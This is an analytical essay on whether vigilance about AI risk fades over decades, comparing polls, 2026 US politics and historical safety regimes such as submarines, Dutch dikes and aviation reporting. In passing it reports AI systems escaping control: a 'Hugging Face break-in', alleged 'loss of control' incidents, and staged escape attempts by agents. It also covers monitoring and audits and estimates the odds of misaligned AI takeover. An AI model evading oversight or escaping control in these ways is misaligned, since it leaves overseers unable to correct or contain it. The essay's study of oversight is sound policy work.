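In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure includes the 35% of Americans who were only somewhat concerned. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

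Question wording and answer options affect all these results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one, which left fewer on either side, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Roser also points out that Pew's 2021 question defined AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first figure in Pew's series is not perfectly comparable with the later ones.

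In an October New York Times and Siena poll cited in the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), less than 1% of voters said AI and data centers were the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

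These results are compatible because a voter can consider many issues major factors but only one the most important. The 56% is also a poor measure of worry about dangerous AI, since the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their effect on electricity bills. Americans' views on AI in 2026 resemble views on pollution in the 1970s, when most Americans wanted more protection but named other problems first.

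### From Bletchley to Paris

Politicians' attention has changed much more than public opinion. In November 2023 Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States also set up government institutes to test such models.

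The next two summits were in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit and gave more prominence to investment and public benefits. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the former American AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

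Pew's measure of public concern was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025, so the public had not lost interest the way governments seemed to. Gallup's measure fell over those years, but there was no sudden drop in worry to explain the new emphasis in Paris. A new American administration and competition with China are more likely causes.

Some US state legislators continued to work on AI safety laws while international interest in safety was low. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Like Dutch environmental laws, these laws advanced after their subject had become less prominent. They are also likely to outlast a summit declaration, because developers have to obey them even when interest in safety is low.

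### The surge from July to October 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response to his resignation with the response to earlier ones. Coxon's post about leaving got more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

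Politicians in both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for talks on a bipartisan safety bill.

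Coxon's argument was not new, so something else must explain why it spread. The Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example two months earlier. Lichtenberg suggests that voters were already angry about data centers, citing polls that had shown majority opposition since about February or March. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are little evidence of whether Coxon was right.

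If anger about data centers drove much of the attention to AI safety, that attention could fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cheaper electricity. Views of a post are also a crude measure of attention, because they include people who scrolled past and a social network can change which posts it promotes from one year to the next.

The surge quickly led to a voluntary agreement, but not to a law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections.

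### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers, including 21 in Ohio. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republican voters did not want a new data center near them either.

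Some members of Congress were still working on AI safety as of 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

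Other evidence from November is less encouraging for people worried about dangerous models. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Many of the politicians interested in AI were also busy with Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centers' electricity costs. The safety bills were still drafts, so the election seems to have increased political attention to data centers more clearly than attention to catastrophic risk.

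The president can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and 259 Democratic representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to join them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that getting this much Republican support would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. He expects narrower measures to pass more easily, such as protection for whistleblowers or money for the government's AI institute attached to a spending bill.

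### Waiting for a warning shot

Wiblin hopes to make use of a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI event that falls short of catastrophe but prompts prevention. Optimists think such events will keep attention high, and may not be necessary. As early as 2023, some rejected the idea that society was ignoring AI risk. Governments had held the Bletchley summit, and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, although AI had done little harm. They expected that as models improved, people would see them fail in small ways and demand stricter rules.

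A later version of the argument is that comparisons with floods and pandemics are misleading, because politicians can often survive disasters that hit other people, but an AI catastrophe might kill them too. On this view, politicians should treat the risk like the threat of war, and the main obstacle is that many of them have not yet understood the danger.

The 2023 optimists were right that people could become alarmed before a catastrophe, but less right that rules would steadily get stricter. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Paris summit followed a month later. The argument from self-preservation only persuades politicians who already believe that AI might kill them. Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent because the American and Soviet governments made their disarmament proposals after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

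*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic. It lists eight conditions for an event to produce effective action:

1. The event is likely to happen.
2. It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse.
3. It makes a strong impression.
4. It happens suddenly.
5. It surprises people enough to change their beliefs.
6. People blame AI for it.
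7. It turns them against further AI development instead of towards it.
8. Somebody has a workable policy ready.

The fourth condition matters most for habituation. If harm grows gradually, people may adjust to each step without ever stopping to reconsider. For example, police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response each time. According to the post, cyberattacks are likely to follow the same course unless one is unusually severe.

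Size alone doesn't make an event effective either. According to the post, COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million excess deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, companies and governments might spend more on AI for defence, which would meet most of the conditions but not the seventh.

Eight conditions are hard to meet together. If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, the chance that it met them all would be

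0.8^8 ≈ 17%.

That view is too pessimistic if several smaller events can have a cumulative effect, which the post accepts is possible. Coxon's resignation led Congress to discuss a bill, even though it was not an accident and harmed nobody. But the post's standard is effective action, not attention, and neither the resignation nor the break-in had met it by December.

The essayist Gwern doubts that people will agree on what counts as a warning. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* he argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people thought Sydney showed how badly developers controlled their models, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily fix. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so many people came to find it funny. As with the near misses that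 Dillon and Tinsley studied, people can use a harmless event to argue that the danger is exaggerated.

Gwern's point explains why the same event can alarm one person and reassure another, but it doesn't mean that nobody will be alarmed. OpenAI's staff, members of Congress and many voters did treat the events of 2026 as warnings. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* concludes that people will recognize a warning only if they already understand what such an event would mean. If so, explaining the risk in a quiet year could affect how people react to an incident years later.

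### Getting used to gradual change

Weather provides the best evidence on how quickly people adjust to gradual change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Frances Moore and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 2 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. It compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year.

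People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but less so if the same temperatures had occurred in recent years. The researchers estimated that people judged what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, so unusual temperatures could stop seeming remarkable within about five years. The mood of the posts did not improve in the same way, which suggests that people still disliked the extreme temperatures they had stopped mentioning.

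Suppose that people compare each year with the average of the period from two to eight years earlier. If temperature rises by g degrees a year, this year will always seem warmer than normal by

5 × g.

At 0.03°C a year, that is 0.15°C. It stays at 0.15°C even after 50 years, when the total rise is 1.5°C.

If people judge AI in a similar way, steady progress would keep them equally surprised, and only faster progress would surprise them more. That would fit Pew's flat trend since 2023. If progress stopped, the surprise would disappear within eight years, even though the systems in use would be just as dangerous. The comparison is loose because nobody has measured what people treat as normal for AI, and because a new model can do things no earlier model did, while a hot week is only more of something familiar.

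Casual observers may also fail to notice when AI progress speeds up. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares AI's monthly advances to racing cars. A spectator beside the track cannot tell a car going 150 miles per hour from one going 400, because both pass too quickly. Similarly, many voters may see a new model as just another product launch, even when engineers can see how it differs from the last one.

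### False alarms

Repeated warnings can also wear people out if nothing follows. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested this by comparing American tornadoes in areas where different shares of earlier warnings had proved false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths than otherwise expected.

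False alarms do not always make people less willing to act on later warnings. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents of the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier evacuation that proved unnecessary did little to discourage people from leaving the next time. One possible reason is that residents can follow a hurricane on television and see that it might have hit them, whereas they see little when a tornado warning proves false.

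There has already been something like a false alarm about AI and elections. In 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the world's greatest short-term threat. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, notes that the worst fears did not come true in the elections of 2024 or 2026. Most Americans evidently kept worrying, though, since 52% told Chapman's pollsters in April 2026 that they feared AI would harm politics.

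Warnings about extinction can be correct even if nothing happens for years. Lichtenberg reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If the chance were 10%, spread evenly over the decade, there would be about a 95% chance of surviving the first five years, so surviving them would be very weak evidence against the estimate. But people who remember the estimate as a prediction of disaster might conclude that he had been wrong. Researchers are more likely to keep the public's trust if they give the odds and the period together and say in advance what would change their minds.

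### Separating habituation from a ceiling

The polls show that most Americans are worried about AI and few are enthusiastic. Whether people are as worried as they should be depends on how serious the hazard is, which polls don't measure. The polls also don't show why Pew's total has been flat since 2023. People may have got used to AI, or nearly everyone inclined to worry may already be worried, so new dangers can't raise the figure much.

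Neither explanation, in its simple form, fits every age group. People aged 50 to 64 became less worried, which a ceiling would not cause, and young adults became more worried, which general habituation would not cause. The overall figure of 52% also can't be a firm upper limit for everybody, because the oldest group reached 61% in 2023. Small changes in the total mean little, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of about two points between two simple random samples of 3,488 people, the number Pew interviewed in 2026.

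Asking how strongly people worry would help more. The share who are more concerned than excited could stay at 52% while those people's average worry rose from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale. Pollsters would also learn more by following the same people over time, which Pew could do because it samples from a standing panel. And they could ask people to name the country's biggest problems without offering a list, because Moore's results suggest that people may stop mentioning a danger long before they stop disliking it.

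An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Each year, researchers would describe the same AI incident to a random half of their sample and then ask everyone how worried they were. If there is a ceiling, the description should have little effect on people who were already very worried but still alarm the others. If people are becoming habituated, it should alarm even the others less each year. Researchers would have to start with an incident that few people had heard of, because most people who followed the news in 2026 already have an opinion about the Hugging Face incident.

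## What the cases share, and what kept vigilance going

Pollsters have tracked American worry about AI for only five years. The records on floods, submarines and dikes are much longer, so they are better evidence of what happens to vigilance long after a scare. The table compares all ten cases. Its fourth column lists who pays for protection, then who benefits from it.

| Case | Feedback from reality | How long vigilance lasted | Who pays; who benefits | Hazard | Money protected? | Who could stop work |
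|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | Damage on many flights, two losses in 135 | About two years, for the seals | NASA; crews | Varied with conditions, such as cold | No | NASA's managers |
| American and Czech floods | Every few decades in most places | Up to nine years (insurance), about 25 (building sites) | Households; the same households | Roughly constant, with some clusters | No | Each household |
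| Environment and nuclear power | Smog daily, reactor accidents rarely | Under ten years (attention), decades (laws) | Industry and customers; nearly everyone | Mixed | No, yearly budgets | Regulators and courts |
| Pandemic preparedness | An outbreak every few years, a severe pandemic far less often | About three years per surge | Taxpayers; everyone | Disputed | Weakly | Not applicable |
| Nuclear weapons | Lesser accidents, no accidental detonation | Decades, then about 15 years of decline | Taxpayers; the public | Fell as safety devices improved | No | Any crew that checked |
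| Bridges | A major collapse every few decades | Under 51 years, for wind | Owners; users | Grew with each larger design | No | Owners and funders |
| Submarines | Four lost outside combat since 1945, none of them certified | About 20 years, then renewed | The Navy; its crews | Constant | Partly, by the certificate rule | Three separate offices |
| Dutch flood defence | Few scares since 1953 | 73 years, unevenly | Taxpayers; mostly the same people | Growing slowly | Largely | Not applicable |
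| AI developers | Several incidents in 2026 | Too early to tell | Developers; the public | Growing quickly | No | The developers |
| Attention to AI risk | New models every few months | Over three years (public), about 15 months (governments) | Taxpayers and developers; the public | Growing quickly | No | Legislators |

Whether people stayed vigilant depended on how they judged the evidence, not on how much feedback they got. NASA's managers saw damaged seals on flight after flight and got used to them, counting each safe landing in favour of the next launch. The Dutch have had few scares since 1953 but still assess their dikes. Dutch law requires them to compare each dike with a fixed limit, so twenty years without a scare do not change the result.

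Vigilance can also lapse when the same people pay for protection and benefit from it. American homeowners who buy flood insurance do both, yet most drop it within a few years. Dutch residents pay a water-board tax for protection against the same hazard, and they can't cancel it after a dry decade. This is the closest the ten cases come to a controlled comparison, but it is a loose one. A great flood could cripple the whole Dutch economy, which gives national politicians an unusually strong reason to act.

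### Mistakes that recur

People kept treating a good record as a margin of safety. Shuttle managers cited earlier landings, the reviewers at Tacoma cited the George Washington Bridge, and the crews at Minot had shipped more than 200 missiles without trouble. Each record came from conditions that no longer held. The earlier shuttle launches were warmer, the George Washington Bridge had a much heavier deck, and the missiles shipped earlier had already been disarmed.

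The cost of protection is also easier to see than the benefit, in pandemic budgets and elsewhere, so a cut looks like a saving until something goes wrong, often after the person who made it has left the job.

After a scare, organizations tend to get money faster than they can use it to build a permanent staff. American health departments hired people on short grants and let them go when the grants ended. Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety work in 2026 and could move them back just as easily.

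Ten cases cannot show which of these mistakes matters most. The Navy and the Dutch are in the table because they seemed to have succeeded, so a feature they share may have had little to do with the result.

### Why the decay times have no useful average

The times in the table run from about 15 months to a generation or more, and they measure things as different as governments' attention, insurance renewals and the choice of building sites. Suppose that attention to a hazard halves every two years and the number of people guarding against it halves every 20. The average half-life is 11 years. But after 11 years attention would be at

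0.5^(11/2) ≈ 2%

of its starting level, and staff at

0.5^(11/20) ≈ 68%.

The average describes neither of them.

Some of the recorded periods of vigilance are also incomplete. Dutch vigilance has not ended, so 73 years is a minimum, and the Navy's first two decades ended with a correction rather than a collapse. An average that left out such cases would make vigilance look briefer than it is. It is more useful to ask which part of the protection decays fastest and whether the rest works without it than to calculate an average. For example, a dam still holds back water when nobody is thinking about floods, but a laboratory needs staff to detect anything.

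### Reviews, funds, audits and the power to stop work

A law that requires periodic review puts a hazard on the agenda even when nobody is worried. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where routine checks found in 2025 that two storm surge barriers did not meet legal requirements. But an agency can skip a review. The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but after a fatal collision near Washington, investigators found no evidence that it had, according to Gizmodo. To prevent such lapses, the Navy can withdraw a submarine's permission to dive if it misses an inspection.

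With earmarked funds, the people who run a programme don't have to win support for its funding every year. Dutch water boards, which raise their own taxes, are the strongest example. The American Prevention and Public Health Fund also had its payments written into law, but Congress kept spending the money on other things.

When the authority to stop work is independent, the people who decide whether to stop will not be blamed for the delay. The Navy divides this authority among three offices, none of which can overrule the others on certification. But in the 1960s the head of the Navy could overrule the whole system, and he let Scorpion sail without the inspections.

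Audits bring in outsiders who are not used to local shortcuts. In the 1980s, the Navy's audits found problems without another submarine having sunk first, but they missed the falsified steel tests for three decades because the paperwork was complete.

Retelling the story of a disaster informs people who joined the organisation afterwards. The evidence for this practice is the weakest, because the Navy's yearly lesson about Thresher is one part of a larger programme and nobody has measured its separate effect. People can also remember a disaster and still learn too little from it, as NASA's managers did between Challenger and Columbia.

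### Near misses in aviation

In October 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood a clearance, and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976.

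Pilots, controllers and mechanics who break a rule unintentionally and report it to the system within ten days avoid a fine or suspension, provided that there was no crime or accident and that the FAA has not found them in violation of a rule in the previous five years. NASA runs the system because it has no role in enforcement. Its analysts remove the names, alert whoever can fix urgent hazards and publish many of the reports.

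This trade does not depend on fear of a crash, which may be why reporting has lasted. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reports an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The yearly total fell to about 66,000 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was back to 106,000 in 2023. More flights and an online form probably account for some of the long-term growth. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA concedes that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable".

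NASA can pass on a warning but cannot make anyone act on it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed data that the FAA already had. According to Michigan Public (2025), it found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when a helicopter and an airliner had come close, among 944,179 commercial flights in and out. In 85 of these, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

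The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", as NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters (quoted in FlightGlobal). Gizmodo reports that officials had reviewed near-collisions case by case, which makes it easy to treat each one as bad luck. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA had not acted on the concerns of its own local controllers.

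The controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that because this had "repeatedly worked as expected", controllers could find it harder to notice when it was failing. The reports gave the FAA a chance to notice a danger its controllers had got used to, but only if someone counted the reports.

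### Planted threats in baggage screening

People are most likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and airport screeners almost never find the weapons they search for. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training does not remove this problem. They gave screeners five sets of X-rays, with threats common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better when threats were common, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the last set, where threats were rare again.

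Many airports try to produce the same effect on the job. Software adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener soon learns whether they caught it. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they miss too many. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items.

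That figure may flatter them. When 51 screeners judged a sample of the pictures, they rated 34% as unrealistic in some way, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. If screeners caught all of the unrealistic ones, their hit rate on the rest would be

(0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 82%.

Screeners have done much worse in tests with real people and objects. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) put the failure rate in a new round at more than half. These results are not comparable with the 88%, because undercover testers choose their hiding places and can carry things on their bodies. One tester had a fake explosive taped to his back, and an officer missed it during a pat-down. A high score on planted pictures is therefore weak evidence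 that the whole checkpoint works.

Managers also have to use the results. GAO, the watchdog that audited American pandemic grants, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported test data they were required to collect between 2009 and 2014. According to HSToday, a later GAO review found that a new process for fixing weaknesses found in covert tests had not fully worked. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra cases did not catch more cancers than having two people screen each image.

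### AI measures that resemble these devices

California already requires developers to report their worst incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Members of the public can report incidents too. Developers must state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test.

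Aviation protects people who report honest mistakes but leaves accidents and deliberate violations open to punishment. A duty to report serious incidents does not by itself provide that protection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Courts may find the suit justified, but a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write down as little as possible. Illinois moved partway toward aviation's approach with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise concerns.

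Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo yearly audits by an independent third party. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from their bill. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with the act, which relies heavily on safety plans that developers write themselves, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The fines are also small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is only 0.6% of a year's revenue, and a delayed release could easily cost more.

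Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, see more than a yearly auditor would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In October Anthropic gave a team from METR nearly the same access as its own staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its findings without a veto and can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can order changes, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

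In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but the programme the company announced with four organizations in November was narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to approved employees, and quotes a critic who says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves who is on the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may tell the public what limits it worked under. This is a useful safeguard because readers can give less weight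 to a report that finds no problems if the assessors had little access.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a nonbinding letter signed by more than 100 people, offers a possible standard. It says that developers should not own the organizations that evaluate them, do other significant business with those organizations, or make their pay depend on the findings.

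Funding for government oversight of AI is uneven. The federal AI institute depends on yearly appropriations, like the health grants that lost much of their value. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of its new AI office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This charge resembles the Dutch water-board tax and should be easier to maintain in quiet years than yearly appropriations.

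The largest gap is that no outside inspector has routine authority to stop a training run. Nor does any neutral body collect reports of minor incidents from every developer and protect the people who report them. Planted tests happen only occasionally, as when OpenAI staged escape attempts with its own agents during its September pause. A regular program would insert fake violations into the logs that human overseers read and record how many the overseers caught. The Hugging Face break-in is still recent, so nobody yet knows whether companies will teach it to employees who join in 2040.

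### Many owners, changing standards and a race

The Navy owns all its submarines, and the Dutch state can set one standard for its main dikes. Neither loses customers to a rival that takes more risks. Their methods may not work for competing companies whose technology changes every few months.

Aviation is a partial counterexample to this objection, because its reporting system has lasted 50 years among competing airlines. An airline loses little when rivals learn about a confusing approach to an airport. AI developers might lose more, since a useful incident report could reveal how they train their models, and a neutral body would have to remove those details as well as the names. A settled standard is also less important than the objection implies, since the Dutch have changed theirs more than once since 1953, but through a public procedure that requires the minister to give reasons.

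Competition is the harder problem, since none of the ten cases shows voluntary vigilance lasting for decades while rivals could gain by dropping it. Competition with the Soviet Union led the Navy to waive its own rules for Scorpion. Laws that cover every competitor reduce that gain. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the state laws reach effectively every major developer in the world, because they apply wherever a model is available to users in those states. It is less certain that a state could enforce them against a foreign company, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

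### What permanent vigilance costs

Each of these devices takes time and money even in years when it finds nothing. Planted threats can raise false alarms, each of which delays a harmless passenger. Somebody has to read 10,000 aviation reports a month. AI developers have to pay for the computing power their monitors use.

Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. After a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight in December 2001, American airports eventually made most passengers take their shoes off, a rule that lasted until 2025. If 600 million passengers a year each lost half a minute, the rule took up five million hours a year. Officials had little reason to end it, because they would have been blamed for an attack but would have got no credit for the time saved.

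A review should therefore be able to remove a rule as well as tighten it. That is easier if the people who write a rule record what danger it addresses, as the Navy's reactor programme does, and what evidence would make it unnecessary. Better scanners would be a good reason to let passengers keep their shoes on, but twenty years without a shoe bomb would be a much weaker one, because the rule may have deterred bombers.

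## What this predicts for AI risk over decades

A developer or government could pay for monitors, audits and planted tests for fifty years and never see them prevent a catastrophe. The case for expecting vigilance to fail under those conditions has five steps:

1. AI remains dangerous for decades.
2. Long stretches of that time pass without a catastrophe.
3. During those stretches, people become less vigilant.
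4. The danger does not fall as fast as their vigilance does.
5. The total risk is therefore larger than it looked at the start.

People who worry about AI already make a similar argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes a version of it to six speakers. They say that people do not feel the danger and that the absence of a past catastrophe makes them complacent, so development continues without enough safeguards.

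### How long AI stays dangerous

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his example that at a steady risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, they would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Holding AI risk at 0.1% a year would still leave the world far from secure, because that comes to about 9.5% a century.

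Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall once humanity has learned to handle its new technologies. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that this will happen soon. People usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Thorstad thinks the best reply is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, and so spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But consumption causes the risk in that model, whereas the risks from AI grow mainly with the technology.

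Carl Shulman is more optimistic. *Duration of the time of perils* gives his reasons for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, such as cheap detection of dangerous germs and local industries that could regrow after a disaster. But vigilance can decay within decades, so even on Shulman's estimate it could lapse well before the risk gets that low.

A more serious challenge is that AI itself might end the danger quickly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the main version of the model, Gan assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI still under human control helps to align its successors. If that assumption is right, there will be no quiet but dangerous decades unless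 somebody slows development.

Other critics doubt that there is any such danger. *Why They Disagree* records the complaint that people who predict doom make up a mechanism when someone asks for one. Nobody can yet settle this by measurement, so the claim that AI stays dangerous for decades is the least certain of the five.

### Whether those decades would be quiet

If the danger does last, a long quiet period is likely even on fairly alarming estimates. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%. If the 25% were spread evenly over the 78 years, the chance of getting through 50 of them without a takeover would be

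0.75^(50/78) ≈ 83%.

A quiet period in this sense can still include many smaller incidents. People who expect most of the risk to come within a few years are the most likely to dispute that such a period will occur.

### Whether people would become less vigilant

The historical cases give this claim mixed support. People let their flood insurance lapse within a few years, but Dutch dike inspections continued because the law required them. AI developers fall between these two cases, since new state laws bind them but they still write most of their own safety rules.

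Vigilance can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) describes how governments move analysts from prevention to whichever crisis is most visible. People who are good at long-range work leave because it keeps being interrupted, and after enough crises nobody is left to do it. Sahoo offers this as theory, but it resembles what happened to American health departments.

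A fall in vigilance, even a large one, raises the risk only if vigilance was reducing it. Safety devices inside American warheads kept working while the crews at Minot skipped their checks. AI might eventually have similar built-in protections, such as training methods that reliably produce honest models, which would make safety depend less on inspectors staying alert.

### Growing capability against growing safety knowledge

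More capable models can do more harm, but researchers also learn how to make models safer. Gan combines the two in a formula for the hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and F′ is how fast that capability is rising. h(F) is the hazard from having a model of that capability in use, and it lasts as long as the model does. k(F) × F′ is the hazard from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet, and it disappears if development stops. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard.

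Gan illustrates the formula with a scenario based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times as hazardous as the proposed limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety. But the scenario's pace of safety research is a guess, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of it lowers the hazard.

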